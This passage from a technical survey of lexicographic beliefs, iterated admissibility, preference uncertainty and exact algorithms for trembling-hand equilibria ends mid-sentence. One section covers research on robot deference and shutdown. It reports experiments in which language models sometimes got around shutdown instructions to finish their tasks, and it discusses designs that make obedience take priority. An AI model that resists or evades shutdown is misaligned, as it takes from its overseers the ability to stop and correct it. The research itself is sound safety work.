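Ann also has to form beliefs about what Bob believes. Brandenburger and colleagues give each player a set of types, as Harsanyi did, but each of Ann's types now has a list of distributions over combinations of Bob's strategy and Bob's type. They call a strategy-type pair *rational* if the strategy is a best choice under the type's list and the list has full support on all combinations of the other player's strategies and types. This is a stronger requirement than full support on strategies alone. If Bob has two strategies and a thousand types, Ann has to leave 2,000 possibilities open instead of two.

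A player can then be irrational by choosing badly or by ruling something out, even if the choice is optimal given what remains. The second kind is important to the theory. Brandenburger and colleagues argue that if Ann considers everything possible, she should consider it possible that Bob rules something out. In one of their games, an Ann who assumes that Bob is rational can rationally play a certain strategy only if she also gives positive probability to an irrational Bob who plays R. R is optimal for every type of Bob in that argument, so an irrational Bob who plays R must have ruled something out.

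The conditions on reasoning then form a sequence:

1. Ann is rational, and so is Bob.
2. Each also assumes that the other is rational.
3. Each also assumes that the other meets condition 2.

The sequence continues without end, and if the players meet every condition, there is *common assumption of rationality*. Each condition has to include all the earlier ones because assumption doesn't carry over to wider events. Ann could assume "Bob is rational and assumes that Ann is rational" without assuming "Bob is rational".

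### Self-admissible sets

The strategies that survive these conditions depend on which types the structure contains. *Cautious Belief and Iterated Admissibility* (Catonini and De Vito, 2023) illustrates this with a game. Ann can stay out, which gives each player a payoff of 2, or enter and try to coordinate with Bob on left or right. She prefers coordinating on left, and he prefers right.

| | Bob picks left | Bob picks right |
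|---|---|---|
| Ann stays out | 2, 2 | 2, 2 |
| Ann enters left | 3, 1 | 0, 0 |
| Ann enters right | 0, 0 | 1, 3 |

The first case has one type for each player. Ann's list has "right" first and "left" second, so staying out is worth (2, 2) to her, entering left (0, 3) and entering right (1, 0). She therefore stays out. Bob's list is "stays out", then "enters right", then "enters left". Picking right is worth (2, 3, 0) to him and picking left (2, 0, 1), so he picks right. Each puts the other's only rational choice first, so each assumes that the other is rational, and all the later conditions also hold.

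Bob's belief is odd because it puts "enters right" before "enters left", though entering left could be rational for Ann and entering right never is. Entering right gives her at most 1, while staying out gives her 2. Bob may still use this order because both ways of entering are irrational for Ann's only type. Suppose we add a second type of Ann whose list is "left", then "right". For this type, entering left is worth (3, 0) and staying out is worth (2, 2), so she enters left. If Bob assumes that Ann is rational, he must now put this case before any case in which she enters right, which makes left the better choice for him. If Ann assumes that Bob reasons this way, she enters left.

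Ranking Ann's mistakes by how much payoff she loses, as proper equilibrium does, would not have changed Bob's original choice. Against "right", Ann gets 1 less by entering right than by staying out, and 2 less by entering left, so Bob would keep the two mistakes in the same order. He changes his mind because of a new explanation for why Ann might enter. According to the supplement, Kohlberg and Mertens (1986) explained that these principles are distinct.

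Brandenburger and colleagues describe the possible outcomes with *self-admissible sets*. Such a set consists of some of Ann's strategies and some of Bob's, with three conditions on each player's part:

1. Every strategy in it is admissible in the whole game.
2. Every strategy in it is still admissible if the counterpart can use only the strategies in the counterpart's part.
3. If a random mixture of strategies always pays the player exactly as much as a strategy in the set, the strategies in that mixture belong to the set too.

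The third condition is there because any belief that makes the original strategy optimal also makes each strategy in the equivalent mixture optimal. A counterpart who assumes the player is rational therefore can't put those strategies later on the list merely because they differ from the original.

The entry game has three non-empty self-admissible sets. Ann stays out in two of them, one where Bob picks right and one where he may pick either strategy. In the third, Ann enters left and Bob picks left. In their first main theorem, Brandenburger and colleagues prove that the strategies consistent with common assumption of rationality form a self-admissible set, though it may be empty in some type structures. Conversely, every self-admissible set arises from some type structure. They interpret a structure with few types as the context of a game, such as shared experience from which the players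 have learned what kinds of people they might meet. An outsider who doesn't know this context can't predict which of the entry game's three sets will apply.

### Completeness and rounds of deletion

To remove this dependence on context, Brandenburger and colleagues consider *complete* type structures. A structure is complete in their sense if, for each player, it contains a type for every full-support list without overlapping levels over the other player's strategies and types, and at least one type whose list lacks full support. Unlike full support, which constrains a single type's belief, completeness constrains the whole structure. A complete structure has infinitely many types, but one exists for every finite game.

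In a complete structure, reasoning about rationality matches a procedure called *iterated admissibility*. The procedure deletes every weakly dominated strategy of both players, then every strategy that is weakly dominated in the smaller game, and continues until nothing changes. In the entry game, the first round deletes "enters right". Against Ann's two remaining strategies, Bob never does worse with left than with right and sometimes does better, so the second round deletes "right". Ann then gets 3 from entering left and 2 from staying out, so the third round deletes "stays out".

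| Condition met by both players | Ann's possible strategies | Bob's possible strategies | Rounds of deletion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rational | Stay out, enter left | Left, right | 1 |
| Also assumes the other is rational | Stay out, enter left | Left | 2 |
| Also assumes the other meets the previous row's condition | Enter left | Left | 3 |

The second theorem is the general result that the strategies consistent with rationality and $m$ levels of assumption are exactly those that survive $m+1$ rounds. There is one more round than there are levels because the first round requires only rationality, with no reasoning about the other player.

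The proof works in both directions. If Ann assumes that Bob meets the first $m$ conditions, the opening levels of her list put all their probability on his meeting them, and together they give positive probability to every strategy of his that survived $m$ rounds. One can merge these levels into a single ordinary distribution under which her strategy is still a best choice, so no alternative weakly dominates it in the reduced game. Conversely, if a strategy of Ann's survives $m+1$ rounds, then for each earlier stage of the deletion it is optimal under some ordinary distribution whose support is exactly Bob's surviving strategies. The proof lists these distributions starting with the most reduced stage, and completeness guarantees that some type of Ann holds a belief of this form about Bob's strategies and types.

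The economist Dale Stahl had required that a player treat strategies deleted in an earlier round as infinitely less likely than those deleted later. Brandenburger and colleagues wanted to derive this order from the players' reasoning instead.

### Why the reasoning cannot go on forever

The third theorem of Brandenburger and colleagues shows that common assumption of rationality, which consists of infinitely many conditions, is impossible in a type structure that is both complete and *continuous*, provided that at least one player's own choice can affect that player's payoff. A structure is continuous if similar full-support types hold similar full-support beliefs. Under these conditions, common assumption of rationality therefore can't be used to pick out the strategies that survive every round.

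The problem is that each player's list is finite. In the entry game, the strategies stop changing after three rounds, but the set of types that meet the conditions keeps shrinking. Some Bobs who pick left meet the first hundred conditions but not the next. Ann has to treat them as infinitely less likely than the Bobs who also meet the next one, which requires another level in her list. Every later condition requires another level too, so no finite list is long enough.

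This matters little for any particular finite game. Two levels of assumption are enough in the entry game, and in every finite game some finite number of levels is enough to pick out exactly the strategies that survive all the rounds of elimination. But Brandenburger and colleagues could not provide a single condition that works for all finite games, and they left open whether the impossibility would hold without continuity.

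### Three changes to the theory

Keisler and Lee (2023), in *Common Assumption of Rationality*, drop continuity. Dekel, Friedenberg and Siniscalchi (2016), in *Lexicographic beliefs and assumption*, keep it but let the levels of a list overlap. Catonini and De Vito weaken caution itself. The papers also use "complete" for different demands:

| Paper | Where a rational player's belief needs full support | What a complete structure contains for each player | Is unlimited reasoning about rationality possible? |
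|---|---|---|---|
| Brandenburger and colleagues | Counterpart's strategies and types | Every full-support list without overlaps, and at least one list without full support | Not if the structure is complete and continuous |
| Keisler and Lee | Counterpart's strategies and types | Every list without overlaps | Yes, in some complete but discontinuous structures |
| Dekel and colleagues | Counterpart's strategies and types | Every full-support list, with or without overlaps, and at least one list without full support | Not if the structure is complete and continuous |
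| Catonini and De Vito | Counterpart's strategies only | Every list, with or without overlaps | Yes, in structures that are rich in a different sense |

Keisler and Lee prove that every finite game in which some player has a choice has a complete type structure where common assumption of rationality is possible. In any such structure, the strategies consistent with common assumption of rationality are exactly those that survive iterated admissibility. But their structure is built for a particular game, and their July 2023 draft leaves open whether one structure could work for every game with the same strategies.

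This seems hard to reconcile with the impossibility theorem. Keisler and Lee show that the theorem can't be fully explained by continuous complete structures containing too many belief hierarchies, as some had thought. They start with a complete structure in which common assumption is possible and add open sets to the type spaces until the structure becomes continuous. Every type keeps the same belief and hierarchy, but common assumption becomes impossible. With more open sets, an event has more parts, and Ann has to give each part positive probability before she can assume the event. The two structures therefore differ in how much caution they require. Whether players can complete the reasoning depends on which sets of types are defined as open, and the players' belief hierarchies don't determine that choice.

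### Levels that overlap

The original theory requires the levels of each list to concentrate on separate possibilities. Dekel and colleagues see no good reason for this requirement. For example, someone may be confident that a coin is fair but have a second hypothesis that it is biased towards heads. Both hypotheses allow heads and tails, so the levels overlap.

Levels can also overlap when one looks at only part of a belief. Suppose that at the first level two players choose independently between A and B with equal odds, and at the second they coordinate on (A, C) or (C, A), again with equal odds. The levels share no pair of actions. But each player considered alone has an even chance of playing A or B at the first level and A or C at the second, so the levels overlap at A.

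When levels overlap, the earlier formula for assumption no longer matches the agent's preferences. Suppose an agent's first level is "friendly" and its second gives "friendly" and "hostile" probability 1/2 each. This agent makes the same choices as one whose second level is "hostile", so both should count as assuming that the counterpart is friendly. But only the second agent satisfies the formula, which requires later levels to give the event probability zero. Dekel and colleagues require only that, within the event, each later level be a weighted sum of the earlier levels, possibly with negative weights. The first agent meets this requirement because its second level gives "friendly" half the probability that its first level does, and so adds nothing to comparisons within the event.

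It was not obvious how this change would affect the theorems, because allowing more beliefs makes more strategies rational but also gives players more cases to consider before they can assume that the other is rational. Dekel and colleagues prove that versions of all three theorems still hold, including the impossibility. They also hold for two other definitions of assumption, so the results don't depend on separate levels, which were a convenience in the original proofs.

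### Caution about strategies but not types

Catonini and De Vito call a type *cautious* if its list has full support on the counterpart's strategies. A cautious type may give probability zero to any number of the counterpart's types. They argue that only strategies affect payoffs in these games, and that full support on types can depend on details of the type structure that don't appear in anyone's belief hierarchy.

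They weaken assumption in the same way. Ann *cautiously believes* an event if there is a level $j$ such that every level up to $j$ gives the event probability 1, and these levels together give positive probability to every strategy that Bob could play if the event were true. Later levels can divide their probability between the event and its negation in any way. If the event is "Bob is rational" and a thousand types of Bob can rationally pick left, Ann has to give positive probability to at least one of them in the levels up to $j$, whereas the original definition would require her to do so for all thousand.

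Cautious belief doesn't generally carry over to wider events either, but it does if the wider event allows the same strategies. Once strategies are no longer being deleted, further conditions may still exclude types of Bob, but no more strategies. The same opening levels of Ann's list can therefore meet all the remaining conditions, so she doesn't run out of levels.

Catonini and De Vito use *terminal* type structures for this approach, which contain a counterpart with the same belief hierarchy for every type in every other structure. In a terminal structure, cautious rationality with $m$ levels of cautious belief again matches $m+1$ rounds of deletion, and the unlimited version matches iterated admissibility. These results also hold if the structure only covers the types from every finite structure. The universal type structure for lexicographic beliefs does this and is also complete and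 continuous, so the unlimited version of this weaker notion is possible there, although common assumption is not.

Completeness alone doesn't guarantee that any state satisfies the unlimited version. For any finite game in which every player has at least two strategies, Catonini and De Vito construct a complete and continuous structure where no state does. A complete structure has a type for every belief about its own types, but it can still lack a type for some belief hierarchy.

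The weaker definition also lets players be certain of each other's caution. In the original theory, Ann sometimes has to consider a type of Bob that rules something out. Catonini and De Vito obtain the same strategies when everybody is cautious, everybody is certain of this, and so on. For any single game, a finite type structure with only cautious types can yield the strategies that survive each round of deletion.

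### The same strategies with ordinary probabilities

The impossibility theorem also led researchers to look for foundations outside this framework. Keisler and Lee list Halpern and Pass (2009) among these attempts, which characterises iterated admissibility with standard probabilities. The procedure therefore doesn't require lexicographic beliefs.

The entry game shows how ordinary distributions can be enough if we use a separate one for each stage of the deletion. Suppose Ann gives Bob's "left" a probability of 0.9 and "right" 0.1, which is a distribution with full support on both of his strategies. Entering left is then optimal for her, because it is worth 2.7 and staying out is worth 2. After the second round, only "left" remains, and entering left is also optimal when "left" has probability 1. Staying out is optimal under some distributions with full support on both strategies, such as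 even odds, but not when "left" has probability 1. Because each distribution has full support on a different set, neither has to both include and exclude the same strategy. A lexicographic list combines them into one belief, with the narrower distribution first.

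## Can uncertainty about preferences replace lexicographic beliefs?

Ann had to consider Bob's strategy R possible even though a cautious Bob would never choose it, so she treated R as a possible mistake. She could instead suppose that Bob's preferences might differ from the ones she expects, making R the right choice for him. She can then be certain that Bob is rational without ruling out either of his strategies.

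Liu (2018), in *Characterizing Assumption of Rationality by Incomplete Information*, proves that every choice is rational for some preferences. For any belief that a counterpart might hold and any of its choices, the proof gives the counterpart a utility of 1 when it makes that choice against an action at the first level of its belief, and 0 otherwise. This makes the choice optimal. Caution therefore no longer conflicts with believing that others are rational.

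But the same construction shows that believing Bob is rational does little by itself to narrow Ann's predictions. If she allows him any preferences at all, his rationality rules out none of his choices, so her predictions depend entirely on which preferences she considers likely.

### From mistakes to preferences

*Characterizing Permissibility, Proper Rationalizability, and Iterated Admissibility by Incomplete Information* (Liu, 2018) starts with an example in which player 2 gets 3 from C, 2 from D and 1 from E, whatever player 1 does. A cautious player 1 must include all three choices in its lexicographic belief. If it expects player 2 to be rational, only C can be at the first level of that belief. If it also expects small mistakes before large ones, the levels are C, then D, then E.

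To turn this into a belief about preferences, Liu adds two utility functions that player 2 might really have:

| Player 2's utility function | C | D | E | Place in player 1's list |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 3 | 2 | 1 | First level, paired with C |
| Alternative that favours D | 2 | 3 | 1 | Second level, paired with D |
| Alternative that favours E | 2 | 1 | 3 | Third level, paired with E |

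Player 1 predicts the same choices in the same order as before, but player 2 is now rational at every level.

The order depends on each utility function's distance from the original. To calculate this distance, Liu squares the difference for each outcome, adds the squares and takes the square root. Player 1 has two choices, so each difference counts twice. The distance is $\sqrt{2(1+1+0)}=2$ for the alternative that favours D and $\sqrt{2(1+1+4)}$, or about 3.5, for the one that favours E.

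Liu points out that this measure can give a positive distance between two utility functions that represent the same preferences. For example, doubling the original utilities to 6, 4 and 2 doesn't change player 2's preferences, but the doubled function is at a distance of about 5.3, farther away than either alternative. Liu therefore gives a second measure, which counts the pairs of choices that player 2 would rank differently. With this measure, the doubled function has a distance of 0, and the two alternatives have distances of 1 and 2. The results hold with either measure.

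### Which solution concepts carry over

Liu translates the solution concepts *permissibility*, *proper rationalizability* and iterated admissibility this way. The first two are versions of perfect and proper equilibrium, respectively, for players who reason about each other but need not be in equilibrium. For each of the three, a choice satisfies the concept exactly when it is optimal for some type that has the original utilities and meets the conditions in the right-hand column.

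| Solution concept | Condition on beliefs about choices, besides caution | Condition on beliefs about preferences, besides caution |
|---|---|---|
| Permissibility | The first level contains only rational choices | The counterpart is rational at every level, and the first level contains only the original utilities |
| Proper rationalizability | Better choices come before worse ones | Nearer utilities come before farther ones, and better choices go with nearer utilities |
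| Iterated admissibility | Choices that could be optimal for a cautious counterpart come before the rest | The counterpart is rational at every level, cautious types with the original utilities come before all others, and they cover every choice that could be optimal for such a type |

Each player must also believe that the other meets the conditions, believe that the other believes this of them, and so on. For iterated admissibility, these beliefs take the nested form of assumption described in the last section. Liu uses a definition by Andrés Perea that requires only one suitable type for each choice, so finite type structures are enough.

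A variant of the example shows how iterated admissibility differs from proper rationalizability. Suppose E gives player 2 a utility of 4 instead of 1 when player 1 chooses B. C is now best against A, and E is best against B, but D is never best. Under iterated admissibility, player 1 must put C and E before D, and only D needs a different utility function to explain it, such as one that gives 5 for D. Under proper rationalizability, a type of player 2 that expects A still prefers D to E, so D comes before E for that type.

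Proper rationalizability doesn't require player 1 to believe that player 2 is rational under its new utilities. Liu gives an example in which all the conditions hold even though player 2's choice is not optimal for the utilities paired with it. The result relies on the order of the utility functions and doesn't need to explain why player 2 made an odd choice. However, we can always construct a belief that meets the conditions and in which player 2 is also rational.

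Because the equivalence holds in both directions, an observer can't tell from a player's choice whether that player doubted the counterpart's rationality or its preferences. Liu proves this only for two-player games in which each player chooses once. With more players, an agent would have to compare distances for several counterparts at once, and Liu leaves open how to combine these distances.

### Replacing the list with ordinary probabilities

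In both of Liu's papers, the beliefs are still lexicographic. Player 1 now explains unexpected choices by unusual preferences instead of mistakes, but still considers some of these preferences infinitely less likely than others. Perea and Roy (2017), whose approach Liu adapts, use ordinary probabilities. They characterise *ε-proper rationalizability*, in which a worse choice has at most ε times the probability of a better one, where ε is a small positive real number.

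If ε is 0.01, player 1 could give C, D and E probabilities in the proportions 1 : 0.01 : 0.0001. Assigning the same proportions to the three utility functions gives the corresponding belief about preferences. Liu notes that every properly rationalizable choice is the limit of a sequence of ε-properly rationalizable ones. But at any fixed ε, a large enough loss from E can still determine player 1's choice.

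Perea and Roy pair each choice with the nearest utility function that makes it optimal. Liu can't use this condition, because with lexicographic beliefs there may be no nearest one. Suppose an agent's lexicographic belief has three levels, each with one action by the counterpart. Option A has a payoff of 1 at every level, and option B has payoffs of 1, 1 and 0, so B is worse because of the third level. Adding any positive amount to B's payoff at the first level makes B optimal, so there is no smallest addition that works. If the agent instead had an ordinary belief that gave the third action probability 0.01, B's expected payoff would be 0.01 lower than A's, and a change would have to be large enough to make up that difference. Liu therefore requires only that better choices be paired with nearer utility functions.

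Uncertainty about preferences does not by itself replace lexicographic beliefs. It lets an agent explain why a rational counterpart might do something unexpected, but the agent still has to rank the possible explanations, either in a list or with small probabilities.

### A set of beliefs instead of a list

An agent can also hold several ordinary beliefs without ranking them. In *Strategic Cautiousness as an Expression of Robustness to Ambiguity*, Ziegler and Zuazo-Garin (2019) represent a player's uncertainty by a set of beliefs. A cautious player's choice must be a best reply to every belief in the set.

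In the game from the last section, Ann gets 1 from U against L or from D against R, and 0 otherwise. Suppose one belief in her set is that Bob will certainly play L, and the other is that he will play L with probability 0.9. U is worth 1 and 0.9 under these beliefs, and D is worth 0 and 0.1, so U is the best reply to both. Suppose Bob's two beliefs are that Ann will certainly play U and that she will play U with probability 0.9. L is worth 1 to him under both, and R is worth 1 and 0.9, so he plays L. In each set, one belief gives the other player's irrational strategy zero probability, and the other gives it 0.1.

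A choice that passes this test is admissible if at least one belief in the set has full support. In the entry game, the two distributions that made entering left optimal for Ann would also form such a set.

However, some sets leave a player with no acceptable choice. If Ann adds the belief that Bob plays L with probability 0.4, D is better than U under that belief but worse under the other two, so neither is a best reply to all three.

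The theory comes from Truman Bewley, who in 1986 modelled agents whose preferences are *incomplete*, meaning that they can't rank every pair of options. *Uncertainty and Robustness of Surplus Extraction* (2018) uses this theory to separate risk from ambiguity. An agent with one belief faces only risk, and an agent with several faces ambiguity. In that paper's setting, a contract can be acceptable even if it is more expensive than another under some beliefs, as long as it is cheaper under others. By this standard, Ann could choose either U or D with her three beliefs. Requiring a best reply to every belief is stricter, and a designer who adopts that requirement also has to decide what the agent should do when no action meets it.

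### What each agent keeps, and what it does after a surprise

The earlier choice between trusting a counterpart and checking it first shows how a set of beliefs differs from an ordered list. Suppose an agent's set contains two beliefs, one that the probability of a hostile counterpart is zero and another that it is one in a million. If checking doesn't reduce the agent's payoff, it ties with trusting under the first belief and is better under the second, so the agent checks. If checking reduces the payoff by 0.01 and trusting a hostile counterpart reduces it by 10, trusting is better under both beliefs. If trusting a hostile counterpart instead reduces the payoff by 10 million, trusting is better under the first belief and checking is better under the second, so neither option is best under both. An agent with only the two-level list, or only the one-in-a-million belief, can always rank the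 two options.

A surprise also affects the three approaches differently. Suppose player 1 expected C from player 2 and saw D. Player 1 should expect C next time if D was a one-off slip, but D again if player 2 has unusual preferences that made D the right choice. The two explanations lead to the same choices in Liu's games, which end after one move, but to different predictions in a longer relationship. An agent that deals with the same counterpart repeatedly therefore has a reason to include both.

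With a set of beliefs, the natural rule is to update each belief separately by Bayes' rule and drop any that gave the evidence probability zero. After a data leak, this works like an LPS, because the belief that the counterpart is certainly friendly gave the leak probability zero and is dropped. The rule works less well for gradual evidence. After seven late deliveries in the earlier example, the probability that the counterpart is unfriendly has risen from one in a million to 0.83 under one belief but is still zero under the other. With a cost of 0.01 and a loss of 10, the agent could choose between its options before the deliveries but can't afterwards.

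| Approach | What the agent stores | After a surprise | Choices it permits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lexicographic belief about choices | An ordered list of distributions | Drops the levels that gave the event probability zero | The best choice at the first level, with later levels breaking ties |
| Uncertainty about preferences | A utility function for each choice that needs explaining, with an order or small probabilities | Infers different preferences and predicts later choices from them | The same as with the corresponding belief about choices, in Liu's games |
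| Set of beliefs | Several distributions without an order | Updates each belief separately | Only best replies to every belief, which may not exist |

Uncertainty about preferences takes the most storage. In Liu's construction, a type of player 2 that ranks its three choices strictly becomes three types with the same belief and different utilities. In a large game, an agent would need a separate utility function for each of the many choices its counterpart might make. But the agent can also learn from these functions what its counterpart wants, and use that in later dealings.

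### A machine that is unsure what a human wants

*Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon, 2025) combines uncertainty about preferences with a lexicographic order, but applies the order to what the agent wants instead of what it believes. In the paper's model, a robot tries to maximise a human's utility without knowing the human's utility function. The human's type consists of this function and random errors in judging utility. The robot starts with an ordinary probability distribution over utility functions and updates it after observing the human's choices between pairs of options.

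The robot can then carry out a new action, do nothing, or defer to the human, who either allows the action or switches the robot off. Suppose the robot thinks the action is worth 10 to the human with probability 0.6 and −10 with probability 0.4, while doing nothing is worth 0. Acting at once has an expected value of 2. Deferring to a human who never errs is worth 0.6 × 10 = 6, because the human stops the bad action. If the human errs one time in ten, deferring is worth 5.4 − 0.4 = 5. But a robot that is certain the action is worth 10 expects 10 from acting and 9 from deferring to this human, so it acts.

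Benavoli and colleagues prove the general version:

- If the human never errs, deferring is always optimal for an uncertain robot and ties with the best alternative for a certain one.
- If the human sometimes errs, a robot that is certain of the human's utilities never defers. An uncertain robot defers if what it expects to learn from the human's decision outweighs the expected errors.

They also ran 1,000 simulations in which the robot learned from 30 noisy preferences. A robot that kept a single best estimate of the utility function never deferred. Robots that kept an approximate probability distribution sometimes did, and the choice of approximation made little difference. If deferring has a communication cost, a robot that is certain of the human's utilities never defers, even to a human who makes no errors.

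The human may also have several conflicting aims. If the robot's designers force such a person to choose between options they can't compare, the person's answers vary over time and look like errors. A robot with a single best estimate then has a reason not to defer, although the human is perfectly rational. Benavoli and colleagues propose letting people report that they can't compare two options. In their model, incomplete preferences come from several utility functions, whereas in Ziegler and Zuazo-Garin's model they come from several beliefs.

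### Lexicographic preferences are not lexicographic beliefs

Benavoli and colleagues set three requirements for shutdown. First, the robot must never block a shutdown that the human has ordered. Second, it must never cause one that the human hasn't ordered. Third, the value of obeying must not depend on the task, as with an emergency stop. They prove that the third requirement makes the robot's utility a sum of two parts, one for the shutdown and one for the task. The first two requirements can then hold for every task only if the shutdown part depends on what the human has ordered.

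A finite bonus for obeying is enough if it exceeds anything the robot could gain from the task. If tasks are worth between 0 and 10, a bonus of 11 is enough for one task, but three tasks together can be worth 30, so the bonus must grow with the number of tasks. An infinite bonus would make the robot useless, because infinity plus 3 equals infinity plus 5 and the robot couldn't choose the better task. The authors therefore use a *lexicographic utility*, a pair of numbers with obedience first and the task second. The robot compares tasks only when its options are equally obedient.

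The paper's title presents such utilities as a requirement, but the argument for them holds only if the number of tasks is unlimited. If the total value at stake is bounded, a large enough finite bonus produces the same choices.

The authors expect a robot to have trouble learning this order from examples. If the data leave out whether the human had ordered a shutdown, the robot learns a general preference for whichever outcome was more common. They recommend building in the order and letting the robot learn only the value of the task. They cite experiments by Schlatter and colleagues in which language models available in 2025, including GPT-5 and Grok 4, sometimes got around a shutdown instruction to finish their tasks. Most of the models resisted more often when the instruction to allow shutdown was in the system prompt, whose instructions developers usually intend to take precedence.

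Such a robot resembles the earlier investor who puts avoiding bankruptcy first, and it can make the opposite choice from an agent with a lexicographic belief. Suppose a robot can finish a task only by a method with a one-in-a-billion chance of making it miss a shutdown order. If it has lexicographic preferences and ordinary probabilities, it skips the task, however valuable the task is, but if it has ordinary preferences and a lexicographic belief that puts the missed order at the second level, it does the task, however harmful missing the order would be.

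The model avoids this problem because the robot's choice fully determines whether it shuts down. When the authors allow for human error, they assume it affects only the value of the task, because they think the shutdown order is simple enough for people to judge correctly. They acknowledge that strict priority is harder to apply to a rule such as "do not kill", since any car journey might kill somebody, so a robot that followed the rule literally could never drive. They consider shutdown more manageable because its consequences are clearer and people can prepare for them, for example by having a qualified pilot ready to take over from an aircraft's autopilot.

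## Can software calculate with infinitesimal probabilities?

A program can represent an infinitesimal $\epsilon$ exactly, by keeping track of its powers, or approximately, by replacing it with a small real number. Exact methods get slow as the problem grows. Small real numbers are fast to work with, but rounding can erase them.

### Lists of coefficients

A program can store a number such as $1-2\epsilon+\epsilon^2$ as its list of coefficients, (1, −2, 1). It adds two numbers by adding their lists entry by entry. To multiply them, it multiplies every entry of one list by every entry of the other, then adds the products that belong to the same power of $\epsilon$.

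Take the two independent counterparts from before, each hostile with probability $\epsilon$. Each is friendly with probability (1, −1), so the probability that both are friendly is

$$(1,-1)\times(1,-1)=(1,-2,1).$$

There are two ways for exactly one of them to be hostile, each with probability $\epsilon(1-\epsilon)$, and the program adds these:

$$(0,1,-1)+(0,1,-1)=(0,2,-2).$$

The probability that both are hostile is (0, 0, 1). The three results add up to (1, 0, 0), so the total probability is exactly 1. The program compares two numbers by the first entry where they differ, as with an LPS.

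Adding two lists of $K$ entries takes $K$ additions, but multiplying them this way takes $K^2$ multiplications. The product is also longer than either factor, so with 50 independent counterparts, the probability that all are friendly is a list of 51 entries. A program can save work by cutting every list to a fixed length, but it then treats the higher powers of $\epsilon$ as zero. If it kept only two entries, it would give "both hostile" a probability of zero, and the agent's belief would no longer have full support on the combinations of types.

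Division is more awkward, and Bayes' rule requires it. Suppose a friendly counterpart delivers late with probability 0.1 and a hostile one with probability 0.9. After one late delivery, the probability of hostility is

$$\frac{0.9\epsilon}{0.1(1-\epsilon)+0.9\epsilon}=9\epsilon-72\epsilon^2+576\epsilon^3-\dots,$$

and the series never ends. The agent can avoid this by skipping the division and keeping $0.1(1-\epsilon)$ and $0.9\epsilon$ as weights. Dividing both by the same positive number wouldn't change which action is best.

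Ordinary rounding can also make the comparison wrong. In the 64-bit arithmetic that most software uses, 0.1 + 0.2 comes out slightly larger than 0.3. If one option's first-level value is 0.1 + 0.2 and another's is 0.3, the program treats them as different and never compares their second-level values. Exact fractions prevent this, but their numerators and denominators can grow very long. The program could instead treat nearly equal values as tied, but then option A may tie with B, and B with C, while A clearly beats C.

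### Trembling linear programs

Comparing two options is much easier than finding a whole strategy. In a two-player *zero-sum* game, where one player's gain is the other's loss, a computer can find equilibrium strategies by *linear programming*, which maximises a linear expression subject to linear constraints. To allow for mistakes, a designer can require every action to have at least a small probability that depends on $\epsilon$. Farina, Gatti and Sandholm (2018), in *Practical exact algorithm for trembling-hand equilibrium refinements in games*, put such problems into a general form:

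$$\max_x\; c(\epsilon)^{\top}x\quad\text{subject to}\quad A(\epsilon)\,x=b(\epsilon),\;\; x\ge 0.$$

Here $x$ contains the unknowns, such as the probabilities of sequences of moves, and the entries of $A$, $b$ and $c$ are polynomials in $\epsilon$. They call this a *trembling linear program* because game theorists call such mistakes "trembles". Its *limit solution* is the limit of the optimal $x$ as $\epsilon$ shrinks to zero.

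Bob's earlier choice between L and R shows why one can't just set $\epsilon$ to zero. L always gives him 1, while R gives him 0 if Ann plays D and 1 otherwise. If Ann plays D with probability $\epsilon$ and Bob plays R with probability $y$, his expected payoff is $1-\epsilon y$. When $\epsilon$ is zero, every $y$ is optimal. When $\epsilon$ is positive, he should make $y$ as small as the constraints allow, which is $\epsilon$. The limit solution is therefore $y=0$, and Bob plays L.

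The algorithm relies on the *basis* of a solution, a selection of variables whose values follow from the equations once all other variables are zero. For a given basis, one can write the solution as a formula in $\epsilon$. A basis is *stable* if it stays optimal for every sufficiently small $\epsilon$. To find one, the algorithm proceeds as follows:

1. Solve the program for an ordinary value of $\epsilon$, such as 1/10, and note the basis.
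2. Expand the conditions for that basis to be optimal in powers of $\epsilon$. A condition holds for all small $\epsilon$ if its first non-zero coefficient is positive or if all its coefficients are zero.
3. If every condition holds, calculate the limit from the formula. Otherwise halve $\epsilon$ and start again.

Farina and colleagues prove that below some threshold every optimal basis is stable. The number of digits needed to write this threshold grows only polynomially with the size of the problem, so the algorithm reaches it after polynomially many halvings. Each round also takes polynomial time.

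Earlier methods solved the program at a guaranteed threshold from the start. For Leduc poker with five card ranks, a simplified poker game with about 9,400 positions, this meant an $\epsilon$ of about $10^{-5883}$, and the calculation took 28 minutes. The new algorithm stopped at 1/2560 and took 7 seconds. The authors also tested a solver by Miltersen and Sørensen that keeps some entries as polynomials and compares their coefficients throughout:

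| Game | Positions | Ordinary Nash equilibrium | Comparing coefficients throughout | Trembling linear program |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leduc poker, 3 ranks | 1,936 | 0.06 seconds | 36 minutes | 2.4 seconds |
| Leduc poker, 5 ranks | 9,376 | 0.4 seconds | over 6 hours | 7 seconds |
| Leduc poker, 9 ranks | 55,216 | 5 seconds | over 6 hours | 52 seconds |
| Goofspiel (a bidding game), 4 ranks | 54,421 | 1 minute | over 6 hours | 3.4 minutes |

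These times are for a *quasi-perfect equilibrium*, in which a player allows for its opponent's future mistakes but not its own. An *extensive-form perfect equilibrium*, in which the player allows for both, took about 23 minutes to find in nine-rank Leduc poker. Quasi-perfect equilibria fit the caution that lexicographic beliefs were meant to express because, unlike extensive-form perfect equilibria, they never include weakly dominated strategies. Farina and Sandholm, in *Equilibrium Refinement for the Age of Machines*, later proposed a version in which only the opponent makes mistakes.

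In all these games, $\epsilon$ is the probability of a mistaken action. To treat a type as infinitely unlikely, a designer could instead give it probability $\epsilon$ in the lottery that draws the players' types. The program's payoff terms would then contain $\epsilon$, which the general form allows. This approach is inferred from the definition and was not tried in the paper.

A more serious limitation is that most situations in which agents meet strangers aren't zero-sum. For example, a buyer and a seller can both gain from a deal. *Trembling-Hand Perfection and Correlation in Sequential Games* (Marchesi and Gatti, 2021) extends the algorithm to games with any number of players and any payoffs. The extended algorithm still runs in polynomial time, but it assumes that the players receive recommendations from a trusted mediator, which two strangers may not have.

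### Ranking the mistakes

A belief with several levels also needs some mistakes to be infinitely less likely than others, as in proper equilibrium. *Polynomial-Time Computation of Extensive-Form Proper Equilibria in Two-Player Zero-Sum Games* (Ganzfried, 2026) gives an exact method that ranks the actions at each decision separately. If a player has three actions of different value, the best gets weight 1, the next $\epsilon$ and the worst $\epsilon^2$. Dividing each weight by the sum of all three gives the actions' probabilities.

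One of Ganzfried's examples shows why the program has to be careful about when it takes the limit. A player can stop and get 1, or continue and then choose between a good action that pays 1 and a bad one that pays 0. Because the player might slip later, continuing is slightly worse than stopping. The method gives these probabilities:

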